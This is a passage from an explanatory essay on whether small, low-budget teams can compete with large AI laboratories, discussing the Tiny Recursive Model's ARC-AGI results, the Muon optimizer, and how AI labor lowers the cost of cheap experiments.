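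The best-known of its tests are ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Training for these puzzles took two to three days on four H100s, which would cost about $500 to $750 at the price used above. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, had scored 37% and 5%. However, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 16% on ARC-AGI-2.

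Large general models have since scored far higher. The test's organizers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. That is about twelve times the small model's score.

The Tiny Recursive Model is also very narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for grid puzzles, sudoku and mazes, and none of them can process language. For the ARC tests, the training data included the example grids from the test puzzles (though not the answers), along with many recolored and rotated copies. This makes the model more like a game program than a small general model. Its results suggest that much of a large model's size is unnecessary for a given type of puzzle, which fits Byrnes's view, but they give little reason to think the same is true of general ability.

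### An optimizer that started in a speed contest

Small groups have had more influence on general AI by improving one part of the training process. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, then working independently of the large laboratories, developed the Muon optimizer with several collaborators. An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of training data.

The weights in each layer form a matrix, and so do the changes to them. Ordinary updates tend to be large in a few directions and tiny in all the others. Muon makes them about equal. In a simple two-by-two case, it would turn

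(10, 0; 0, 0.1) into (1, 0; 0, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The second direction, which would have changed a hundred times less than the first, now changes just as much. The useful but weak signals in an update then have more effect. (An exact calculation would be slow for large matrices, so Muon uses a quick approximation.)

Jordan tested Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Adding Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A run of that length uses 3.3 GPU-hours, which costs less than $10, so individuals could try many ideas. The contest had an exact score and a bounded problem, two of the conditions that help small teams in games.

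The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted Muon for large models. In early 2025 it reported that Muon needed only about half as much computing as AdamW, the standard optimizer. It trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, using a version of Muon with an added safeguard against numbers growing out of control at that scale. Jordan joined OpenAI.

The gain may be smaller than Moonshot's figure. Kaiyue Wen and three colleagues at Stanford later compared Muon and similar optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best of them trained models with 100 million weights about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. Either way, a few people with little money found something that large companies wanted. They didn't overtake those companies, though, because anyone could use the published method, and the companies with the most processors had the most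 to gain from it.

### Adding AI labor to a small team

AI systems that write code and run experiments give small teams more labor, which used to be the largest cost in projects with cheap computing. Suppose a researcher costs $400 a day and needs a day to program and run an experiment that uses $10 of computing. If an AI system cuts the researcher's time to an hour, or $50, the cost of the experiment falls from $410 to $60, plus whatever the AI system costs. If the experiment uses $10,000 of computing, the total falls only from $10,400 to $10,050.

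The benefit is therefore greatest where experiments cost little to run, as in Jordan's speed contest or Wagner's search for counterexamples. A team of three could also take on work it previously had no one to do, such as writing a fast simulator. But AI systems can't remove the need for large training runs, which remain the main obstacle to competing with the leading general models.

Large laboratories also gain labor from AI. If AI makes every researcher five times as productive, a team of three can do the work of 15, while a laboratory with 1,000 researchers can do the work of 5,000. The laboratory can also run far more experiments at once and use its best models before anyone else. The OpenAI model that made progress on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026 was not available to outside teams.

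If AI systems learn to invent better training methods, a laboratory could use them to find Byrnes's cheap algorithm before a small team does. Byrnes disagrees, because he expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines and software libraries. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that comparison, since a search engine can't prove a theorem. They are weaker evidence that AI systems can find a new learning algorithm. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, but a promising algorithm may look useless until someone tests it at the right scale.

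Small teams can rent the models that laboratories release, or download open models that are some months behind the best. Either way, they rely on someone else's large budget, as in mathematics.
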